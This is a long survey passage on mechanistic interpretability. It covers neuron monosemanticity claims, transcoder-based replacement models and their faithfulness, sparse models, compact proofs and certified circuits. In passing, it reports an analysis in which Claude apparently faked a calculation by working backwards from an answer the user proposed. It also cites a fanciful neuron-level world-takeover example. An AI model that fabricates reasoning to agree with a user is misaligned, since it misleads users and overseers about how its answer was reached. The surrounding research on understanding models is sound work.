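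In the essay, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2–4%. The Hindustan Times also reports that in a random sample of 500 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, about 70% had one main meaning. The 2023 project had found 1.7% of the same model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

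### Objections and new evidence

One OpenAI employee thought people might remember the essay as "a major moment in scientific history". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considered it good work that others had overhyped, and pointed out that the increase from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken his claims too far.

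Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The "do it yourself" neuron illustrates the disagreement, because no property of the text unites "iy" with that phrase. The neuron's history connects them, and a researcher who knew only the main meaning, "iy", would not predict that the phrase activates the neuron. Cammarata can reasonably claim that the grouping isn't arbitrary, but that doesn't establish that the neuron has one meaning.

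His best reply is that apparent polysemanticity is often the observer's mistake. Mowshowitz quotes an example from a frontier language model, where a neuron responded mostly to "pr" but also to some Bengali and to web addresses in Base64, which encodes text as seemingly random letters and digits. The mixture looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words in both. Here the single meaning predicts the odd cases, so this is a much stronger example than "do it yourself".

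Nanda also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture. In the Hindustan Times' illustration, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The example is fanciful, but the objection is sound. In an XOR network, one neuron might clearly mean "a is true" and another "b is true", and a reader with perfect descriptions of both would still not know that the network computes XOR. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

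The objection also helps reconcile Cammarata's 90% with a claim by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata is counting neurons whose main function he can name, while Hilton's figure is about how the model works as a whole.

On 10 November, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published a companion paper that makes more careful claims than the essay. They report that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that a majority have either one type of role or one that matters far more than the others. To defend the focus on strong activations, they kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations in each forward pass and found that the model's loss rose by just 2.9%. If this is right, a description that fits only strong activations covers most of what the model uses, at least on average.

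The sparsity figure came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5%, so weaker activations matter more there than in the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. The share fell with size in all four families of dense models, which use all their neurons for every token. That supports Cammarata's optimism about larger models. But the number of neurons still rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Someone following a computation has to read every neuron involved, so the number may matter more to them than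 the share.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap reached a conclusion similar to Cammarata's by looking at neurons' outputs. When a neuron is active, it adds its activation times one fixed vector to the model's running state. In the cases they sampled, this contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't contradict the many findings that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because it measures only what a neuron adds on a given occasion. The "John" neuron, for example, responds to unrelated inputs but adds one concept at a time. Shone and Dunlap also found neurons useful for detecting harmful text, though usually less so than trained classifiers.

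### How much of the change comes from the standard?

The 1.7% and 90% results differ in several ways, including the model (GPT-2 XL from 2019 versus Qwen3-32B from 2025) and the unit being counted. A neuron in Qwen3-32B can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately. A neuron that detects Colorado when positive and French verbs when negative would count as two successes, although its two jobs are unrelated. If success at one pole were independent of success at the other, a 90% success rate for poles would mean that 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole.

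The GPT-2 XL figures are more comparable because they concern the same model. Chance can't explain the difference either, since a sample of 500 gives a margin of error of only about four percentage points. That leaves better tools and a different standard. The 2023 figure depended on whether a language model could predict activations from an automated description. This can fail because the neuron is messy, but also because the description is poor or the predictor misuses a good one. The 2026 figure depends on a judgement that the neuron has one main meaning, which is possible even if nobody can predict its activations well. The published figures fill two corners of a table:

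| GPT-2 XL descriptions | Pass the 2023 test | Have one main meaning by the 2026 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Written with 2023 tools | 1.7% | ? |
| Written with 2026 tools | ? | About 70% |

To separate the two causes, a researcher could run the 2023 test on the new descriptions, with the same predictor and cut-off. If 50% of the neurons passed, better descriptions would explain most of the change. If only 5% passed, the new standard or the limits of the old predictor would explain most of it, and repeating the test with a modern predictor would show which.

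Cammarata explains in a footnote that the share of neurons with one job depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one views as "one thing". The Titanic neuron, for example, also activates weakly for steam engines and other voyages. Counting only strong activations, he estimates from small samples that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He regards any single score as a rough pointer and says he included one because early readers felt lost without it.

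A control could show whether the standard is too loose. A researcher could mix the activating passages of two neurons with unrelated meanings and present them to the same AI agents as a single neuron. If the agents still found "one main job" for most of these artificial polysemantic neurons, the 70% and 90% figures would be weak evidence about real ones. The figures would be much more convincing if the agents nearly always noticed the mixture. The descriptions should then predict a neuron's activations on text from several sources, including passages that activate it weakly and passages that resemble the activating ones but leave it inactive.

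To test Nanda's objection about combinations, a researcher could replace the activations of all the neurons in a layer at once with predictions from their descriptions. Repairing the damage from one ablated neuron isn't enough, because the other neurons keep their real activations, which may supply whatever its description left out. When all the activations are replaced, errors too small to matter for one neuron could add up, or could destroy information stored in the relation between several neurons. If the model still worked, the descriptions would together contain most of what later layers need from that layer.

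## Can an explanation of a substitute model count as an explanation of the original?

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has built readable substitutes for every MLP in a model, rather than replacing one layer's activations with predictions from descriptions. The model with these substitutes is called a replacement model. Researchers identify the steps the replacement model takes and claim that the original takes the same steps.

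*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a case in which Claude appeared to calculate cos(23423). Anthropic's analysis suggested that Claude was guessing, by working backwards from an answer the user had proposed. This conclusion could be wrong if the replacement model used in the analysis works differently from Claude.

### Building the replacement model

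A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as features, while a transcoder uses features to predict an MLP's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a transcoder as a wider MLP that approximates the original with few units active at a time. Researchers can use it to trace the effect of one feature on another without going through the original neurons.

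Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the running state at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. For the third layer, for example:

a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here x₃ is the running state, a₃ holds the activations of the third layer's features, and ŷ₃ is the predicted MLP output. E and D are learned weights, and JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the prediction error across all layers and penalizes active features.

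Ameisen and colleagues built replacement models with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. The largest replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with over 80% confidence, so that easy cases would not inflate the figure. Errors in the replacement's early layers changed the inputs to its later layers.

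To study a single prompt, they remove this discrepancy. They copy the attention weights and the scaling factors that keep activations in range from the original model's run. They also add an error term to each predicted MLP output, equal to the difference between the original output and the transcoder's prediction. This "local" replacement model matches the original exactly on that prompt. The match is not evidence for the explanation, because the error terms would produce it however bad the transcoder was.

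### Attribution graphs and their scores

With these values frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is simple to calculate:

effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

An attribution graph shows these effects as connections between nodes, which are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible output tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the connections responsible for about 98% of the influence that remains. This leaves about one in ten nodes and one in 500 connections. They call the thresholds arbitrary, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same two figures. After this pruning, Ameisen and colleagues group similar features by hand.

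*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the two scores they give a graph. Completeness is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or prompt tokens instead of error terms, with nodes weighted by their influence on the output. (This is unrelated to the 2022 definition of completeness, in which researchers remove the same parts from a circuit and a model.) The replacement score is the share of paths from prompt to output that pass only through features.

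Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error term. The feature gets half of its own input from the prompt and half from another error term. The output has a weight of 1 and the feature 0.8, so:

completeness = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) = 0.67

replacement = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

Completeness partly counts a path that an error term interrupts, while the replacement score doesn't count it at all. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder's graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

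The difference in replacement scores may largely reflect path length. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. If each step keeps the share of input given by the completeness score, the expected replacement scores are about 0.60 (0.80^2.3) and 0.40 (0.78^3.7). This calculation is rough, but the results are close to the reported scores. A replacement model might therefore score higher by taking fewer steps than the original model does.

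Pruning lowers the scores because removed nodes count as errors. On a prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes, 0.70 for the default graph with 55, and 0.58 for one with 27.

Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a third-party summary of the work, reports that only about 25% of prompts gave satisfying insight. One reason is that the graphs take attention weights as given. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't explain why the model attended to it, which is what induction heads explain. For a scrambled request for malicious code, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why Claude refused. The graphs also leave out inactive features, although a model may give an answer because something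 has suppressed a feature that would have prevented it.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Addition is one of the clearest cases. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=", the graph shows several parallel paths. In the path for the last digit, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, with features for numbers near 30 and near 59 contributing to a feature for sums near 92. Together, the paths give 95. The claim is that Claude combines rough estimates with a memorised table for the last digit, instead of carrying as people do on paper.

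Ameisen and colleagues tested this on the original model by setting groups of features to the negative of their usual values. Suppressing "ends in 6" weakened the whole last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact. Claude then answered 98, which keeps the tens digit but has the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the size features on the inputs weakened the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path. This is good evidence that the original model has two partly separate paths.

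The exact wrong answers are less convincing. If suppressing the 6 makes Claude add 9 to itself, suppressing the 9 should make it add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise readers to treat such "numerology" with some skepticism.

Some of the agreement between the graph and the interventions was also nearly guaranteed, because the researchers calculated direct connections from the weights and frozen attention patterns, then kept the same patterns frozen during the interventions. If the graph shows that A activates B, which activates C, suppressing A will almost inevitably weaken B. The test is whether C and the answer also change as predicted. The researchers usually changed several features at once and reported the range of layers where the effect was largest, and both choices make the test easier to pass.

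They also ran broader tests on the 18-layer model. Across 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When they made the same change in the original and the local replacement model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but they diverged over more layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for effects that pass through a few layers than for effects that pass through many.

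### Matching the outputs by different steps

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025), Chris Olah of Anthropic argues that the move from autoencoders to transcoders created a new risk, because a transcoder can get the right result by a different method from the model's. This is a problem because a transcoder is supposed to show how the model calculates something, while an autoencoder only has to describe what the activations contain.

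He demonstrates this with a network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. It uses two units per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on varied inputs learned the original network's ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, almost exactly. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a new feature that detects p and outputs the whole answer. The original network has no such feature and processes p like any other input.

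The sparsity penalty favours memorisation because handling p correctly takes three active features, one for each 1, whereas the memorised feature handles p alone. Olah found that both more repetition and a stronger penalty made memorisation more likely.

Suppose the memorised feature has an activation of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which it writes to the first three outputs. On p the activation is 1, so the outputs are correct. If the second input falls to 0.8, the original gives (1, 0.8, 1), but the feature gives (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) unless other features make up the difference. In the replacement, the second input affects the first output, which never happens in the original.

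Olah's proposed remedy uses this difference. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. He added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, which removed the memorised feature, although some other features were still slightly off. He doesn't think the match should be perfect in real models, because superposition should add small effects to the Jacobian that an explanation needn't reproduce. A transcoder could also learn to manipulate its Jacobian. He presents all of this as preliminary and says he has low confidence in it.

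An ordinary transcoder can diverge only so far from the original model, because it has to match the model after every layer. Olah compares this to two sorting programs, which would probably be using the same algorithm if they had the same contents in memory after every step. A cross-layer transcoder also predicts every MLP's output, but it has more freedom because it can calculate a late output directly from early features.

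*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at ICML 2026, tested this in a toy model of true-or-false logic, where the model's real steps were known. The transcoder could rewrite a multi-step circuit as a sum of single-step circuits without changing the outputs.

A small example shows why training might favour this. Suppose a model's first MLP calculates h = a AND b, and its second calculates h AND c. A faithful replacement has one feature for each step, and both are active when a, b and c are all true. A cross-layer transcoder could use two first-layer features instead:

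- One is active when a, b and c are all true. It writes h to the first MLP's output and the answer to the second's.
- The other is active when a and b are true but c is false. It writes only h.

This gives the right MLP outputs for all eight inputs and never has more than one feature active, so the penalty is lower. But the graph would show the answer coming straight from the inputs. A researcher could expose the mistake by erasing h after the first MLP. The original would then no longer produce the answer, but the replacement would still write it.

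Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed something similar in the 18-layer model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from separate transcoders had a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in the first layer, which made the graph easier to read. But only the longer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph misdescribes it. The toy model proves that such errors can happen, but we can't tell from it how common they are in language models.

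### Splitting the original weights

Parameter decomposition avoids training a substitute and splits the model's own weights into parts. Braun and colleagues introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition in 2025, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey followed it with stochastic parameter decomposition the same year. As Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) note in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, both write the weights as a sum of simple components. The approach has its own versions of three familiar criteria:

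- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** the network needs as few components as possible for any one input.
- **Simplicity:** each component is as simple as possible. The simplest kind of matrix has a rank of 1, meaning that it reads one direction and writes one direction.

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the only inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Here are three ways to split it, with a slash between the rows:

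| Components | Number needed per input | Rank of each |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1 / 1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| (2, 1 / 0, 0) and (0, 0 / 1, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| (1.5, 1.5 / 1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5 / −0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |

All three are faithful, but only the last also does best on the other two criteria. Its second component outputs zero for the input (1, 1) and could be removed for that input, and its first component could be removed for (1, −1).

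This kind of faithfulness leaves no error term, because the components add up exactly to the original. But a matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, so the claim that these components are the network's mechanisms depends on minimality and simplicity, which are assumptions about what mechanisms look like. The best split also changes with the data. If the inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1), it would separate the columns of the matrix instead.

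For large models, the method has mostly been a proposal for future work. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues described its early successes as small in scale. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) still reports that researchers have yet to identify a readable way to divide up the weights of ordinary models.

### Training a model to be readable

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained new transformers that are easier to interpret. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Ordinary models are "dense", with almost no zero weights.

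The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss when everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Removing the circuits badly damaged performance on the tasks.

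One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the detector to find the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, while a pruned attribution graph often has tens of thousands of connections, though it usually describes a harder task in a larger model.

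Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It led to a successful prediction, which is stronger evidence than a good score. The model estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. With two open brackets, the average is 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model did make this mistake, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite one. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that they average too.

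Some circuits were less tidy. Gao and colleagues interpreted three by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Some nodes also had other functions outside the task. The researchers acknowledge that fixing the rest of the model at its average is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* offers further support, reporting that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models could be explained one at a time, unlike those in dense models.

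Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. In a model with a given total number of weights, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

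A circuit in a sparse model uses that model's own weights, so explaining the sparse model requires no substitute. But if the researcher wants to explain a dense model, the sparse model is itself a substitute. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two with "bridges", small networks that translate activations between the dense and sparse models at every layer. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together so that a run could start in one model and finish in the other.

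Researchers changed the value that records the type of quotation mark in a four-layer sparse model, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect.

These results show that the translated directions influence the dense model, but a direction can influence a model without being part of its normal computation. Requiring the two models to match at every layer leaves less room for them to work differently, as in Olah's sorting example. Predicting the dense model's intermediate states and answers after interventions that the researchers had not used in training would be stronger evidence.

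## Can an explanation be judged by what it lets us prove?

Most of the tests described so far check an explanation on a sample of inputs or interventions, so a researcher can miss a case that would refute it. A mathematical proof covers every case. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging an explanation by how much it helps to prove that a model reaches a certain accuracy. A good explanation should make the proof shorter, and the proof should guarantee an accuracy close to the model's real accuracy.

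Some proofs about a model's accuracy require no understanding of how the model works. Running a small model on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is as long as the whole calculation. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work, because this is true of every model. An explanation is useful if it allows a proof that is much shorter than checking every input and guarantees an accuracy well above 0%.

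Each proof has two parts. One is a general argument that a certain program never returns a number above a model's true accuracy, whatever the model's weights. The other is the record of running that program on a specific model. The record is far longer, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

The program uses the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation in which the unexplained parts take whatever values reduce the model's performance most. A researcher therefore doesn't have to choose between zeros, averages and resampled activations, a choice that can greatly change a faithfulness score.

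### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to check them all.

The models use a simple mechanism in which the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 40 times as much attention as 47. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does a route around the head from the last number to the output.

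Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation. Here are five of them:

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The head and the direct route add up, and order hardly matters | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also, numbers well below the largest get little attention | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
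| Low-rank | Also, a few simple patterns describe the attention scores and the direct route | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Quadratic | The same, with a cheaper limit on what those patterns miss | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The last three cost about the same, partly because Gross and colleagues found no shorter way to check that the head copies correctly.

### How understanding removes cases

The cubic proof gets most of its savings from one fact about attention. Take the input (12, 40, 7, 23), and compare the model's score for 40 with its score for some wrong answer. If we ignore the small effect of position, each number pushes for or against 40 by an amount that depends only on that number and the last one, 23. The model prefers 40 if the pushes add up to more than zero. Suppose they are −10 for 12, 100 for 40, −4 for 7 and 1 for 23:

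(12, 40, 7, 23): −10 + 100 − 4 + 1 = 87

(12, 40, 12, 23): −10 + 100 − 10 + 1 = 81

(7, 40, 7, 23): −4 + 100 − 4 + 1 = 93

The first total is the average of the other two. If the model gets both simpler inputs right, it must also get the first one right, so the proof can skip it.

The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are about 87,000 ways to choose these three, each with a few ways of repeating them. The program also assumes the worst possible order instead of trying every order. These shortcuts, along with some reuse of intermediate results, make the proof about four million times shorter than brute force and lower the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

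The sub-cubic proof relies on the head having learned to attend more to larger numbers. In one of the models, the largest number usually raises the right answer's score by at least 7 relative to any wrong answer. A smaller number could typically raise a wrong answer's score by up to 43 relative to the right one if it got as much attention as the largest. But a number one below the largest gets only a third as much, which reduces 43 to about 13. At three below, the figure is 1.1, and at four below it is 0.3. Once a number is far enough below the largest, it makes little difference which number it is, so the program can test only the worst one. However, the proof doesn't cover about 6.9% of inputs, where another number is too close to the largest.

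These reductions in computation grow with the size of the task. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, far more than training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed at least 88.4% accuracy, while the estimated true accuracy was 99.5%.

### Small errors that add up

The quadratic proof's low guarantee comes from what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. The model calculates its attention scores by multiplying four matrices. Each matrix consists of a few simple patterns and a small remainder that looks like noise. The program can calculate the effect of the patterns with little compute, but it must also bound the effect of the remainders.

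In one model, the remainders change the difference between two numbers' attention scores by at most 1.85. Raising a number by 1 adds about 7 on the same scale, so the remainders are harmless. But the program can find the figure of 1.85 only by multiplying out the matrices, which is the work that a shorter proof is supposed to avoid. Cheaper methods give much higher limits:

| Method | Limit on the error | Equivalent difference between numbers |
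|---|---|---|
| Multiply the remainders and look at every entry | 1.85 | Less than 1 |
| Multiply them and calculate how far the result can stretch a vector | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Calculate how far each one can stretch a vector, then multiply those figures | 43 | 6 |
| Combine the largest differences within each matrix | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four remainders | 2,732 | 390 |

With a limit of 43, the program can't rule out that the model attends more to 34 than to 40. With a limit of 2,732, it can't rule out any such confusion, because the numbers only go up to 63.

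The third row shows how the errors compound. The four remainders can stretch a vector by factors of about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30. (The limit of 43 is higher because it concerns the difference between two scores.) The full stretch would occur only if each matrix sent its output in the direction that the next one stretches most. The matrices in the real model don't align this way, but Gross and colleagues know of no short argument for why. They suspect that there often isn't one, which would make the problem worse in networks with more layers.

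The remainders seem to contain some unexplained structure, however. When Gross and colleagues replaced them with random numbers from the same distribution, the largest error was usually about 1.3, well below the largest error with the actual remainders.

A fair comparison of explanations has to hold proof length fixed, or ask which explanation gives the shorter proof of the same guarantee. Ranking them by the guarantee alone would be a mistake. Across all the strategies, proofs that used more understanding gave looser guarantees, because a shorter description of a model usually leaves out more. Among proofs of the same kind and length, the guarantee was tighter when the explanation fitted the model better.

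### Two other toy tasks

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used the standard to compare rival explanations. They studied small networks that combine two reorderings of five objects into one. There are 120 such reorderings, which gives 14,400 possible pairs. Two earlier groups had described different algorithms for the same kind of network.

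Wu and colleagues found structure that both groups had missed. In their explanation, changing the inputs only relabels the possible answers, so an ideal network would prefer the right answer by the same margin for every pair of inputs. Their program uses the explanation to build this ideal network, then calculates its margin and an upper bound on how much the real network's output can differ from the ideal output. If the bound for a pair is too small to overturn the margin, the real network must get that pair right.

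For 45% of the networks Wu and colleagues trained, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy and ran three times faster than brute force. This result is modest, but they could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. That favours their account, but it doesn't show that the earlier ones were false, and they regard their own as a step towards unifying the two.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied networks that do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Earlier researchers had explained most of such a network but treated its MLP as a black box, or described it by listing its output for every input. Such a list is accurate, but it can't shorten a proof because it compresses nothing. According to Wu and colleagues, the paper found that the MLP's neurons together approximate an integral, and used this to prove a bound on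 the network's error in linear time.

### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan, whose four grades of minimality came up earlier, instead prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full network's for every input in a small region. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network that takes a single input and gives both outputs. They then use a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property of a network for a whole range of inputs. Here the property is that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount. When searching for a circuit, they remove a component only if the verifier can still prove this for the circuit without that component.

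They tested this on four image networks. Each region consisted of three test images and every variation in which no pixel changed by more than a small amount (0.01 for handwritten digits). For comparison, they ran the same search but checked only the three images themselves:

| Task | Components in the network | Ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that hold throughout the region | Certified circuit | Time to find the certified circuit |
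|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a taxiing aircraft | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

All the certified circuits hold throughout their regions, and they are only slightly larger than the circuits found by the ordinary search. The ordinary search took less than a second, but most of its circuits failed on images almost identical to the ones used to find them, which is a serious weakness in circuits selected on a few examples.

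Hadad and colleagues can also certify that a circuit still works when the removed components are set to any value they take for inputs in a region. Ordinary circuits, found by replacing removed components with zeros or averages, passed this test between 33% and 63% of the time.

The guarantees are narrow, though. When Hadad and colleagues let the pixels of the digits change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average certified circuit grew to 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons. A circuit that includes almost the whole network is faithful but explains very little. The circuit's score for the right digit could also differ from the full network's by as much as 2 points. And a certified circuit only lists components, without explaining what they do.

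They also prove that a simple greedy search finds a circuit from which no group of components can be removed, provided that adding a component never breaks a faithful circuit. Adding a component never does so if any mixture of activations from different inputs in the region could also arise from a single input. Real networks may not meet this requirement. Even the three-unit network that Makelov and colleagues used fails it, because its first and third units are always equal.

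### The case for and against proof

The best argument for compact proofs is that an explanation can't pass the test by being persuasive. Wu and colleagues require their program to return a valid guarantee whatever explanation they give it. A false but convincing explanation may reduce the guarantee to zero, but it can't raise it above the model's true accuracy. The test also penalises explanations that are accurate only because they include everything, since these don't shorten the proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes compact proofs as a way to assess accuracy and simplicity together.

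A bad result is harder to interpret, because the explanation may be wrong, it may be right about a noisy model, or the researcher may not have found the best proof. Gross and colleagues raised the sub-cubic guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% without changing their account of how the model works. They used a better inequality, which stopped the program from combining worst cases that could not occur together.

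A researcher can also get a good result without having found the algorithm. The cubic proof has the best combination of length and accuracy in the first table, but it relies mainly on how attention works in any model of this design. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that they had said little about what the model does until they reached the shortest proofs, and they report that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights. A short proof can therefore provide very little understanding, though whether an explanation has to provide any is a separate question.

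The method also needs a precisely defined property. "Outputs the largest number" is easy to define for every input, but "answers honestly" is not. All the models here are also tiny. Hadad and colleagues note that verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models. Gross and colleagues leave open whether their approach can scale, which they argue depends largely on whether researchers can understand large models faithfully.

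The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, is more pessimistic. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal", though ARC values the work as a starting point for alternatives. One alternative, which Gross and colleagues suggest themselves, is to estimate how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst. Such an estimate could treat the four remainders as unrelated and conclude that they mostly don't reinforce one another. It would probably be right about most models, but it would not be a proof, and it could fail in a model whose errors do reinforce one another.

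## Must an explanation also be understood and useful?

A program can check a compact proof even if nobody understands the explanation behind it. But most researchers hope to understand the model themselves, and many also want to use what they learn to monitor or change it. They disagree about whether an explanation that helps with neither understanding nor practical use has failed as an explanation.

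### Explanations inside the network

Kola Ayonrinde of the UK AI Security Institute and Louis Jaburi, an independent researcher, argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a trained network already contains explanations of its own behaviour. These are the internal steps that produce each output, and an explanation of the network has to match them. They contrast this view with treating the network as an oracle, whose predictions one can trust only because of its track record.

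Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument depends on generalisation. To do well on new inputs, a network has to use regularities in its training data, and a regularity takes less space to write down than the data it covers. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's movements. They think researchers can find the network's own version of such regularities. The argument gives little reason to expect a tidy explanation where a network has memorised its answers or relies on "bags of faulty heuristics", and they accept that some networks do.

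In their terms, an explanation has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate states closely match the network's activations at each layer, for a given set of inputs. This is a version of mechanistic faithfulness. They place it at the middle of the three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in 1982: the goal of a computation, the algorithm, and the physical implementation. For the indirect object task, these might be naming the recipient, crossing out the repeated name, and multiplying certain matrices. Researchers already know everything about the multiplications and usually know the goal, so they have to find the algorithm.

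The definition makes the aim clear but doesn't include a test. A researcher has to translate between an algorithm's states and a network's activations to say whether they "match". Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough translation can match a network to algorithms it doesn't use.

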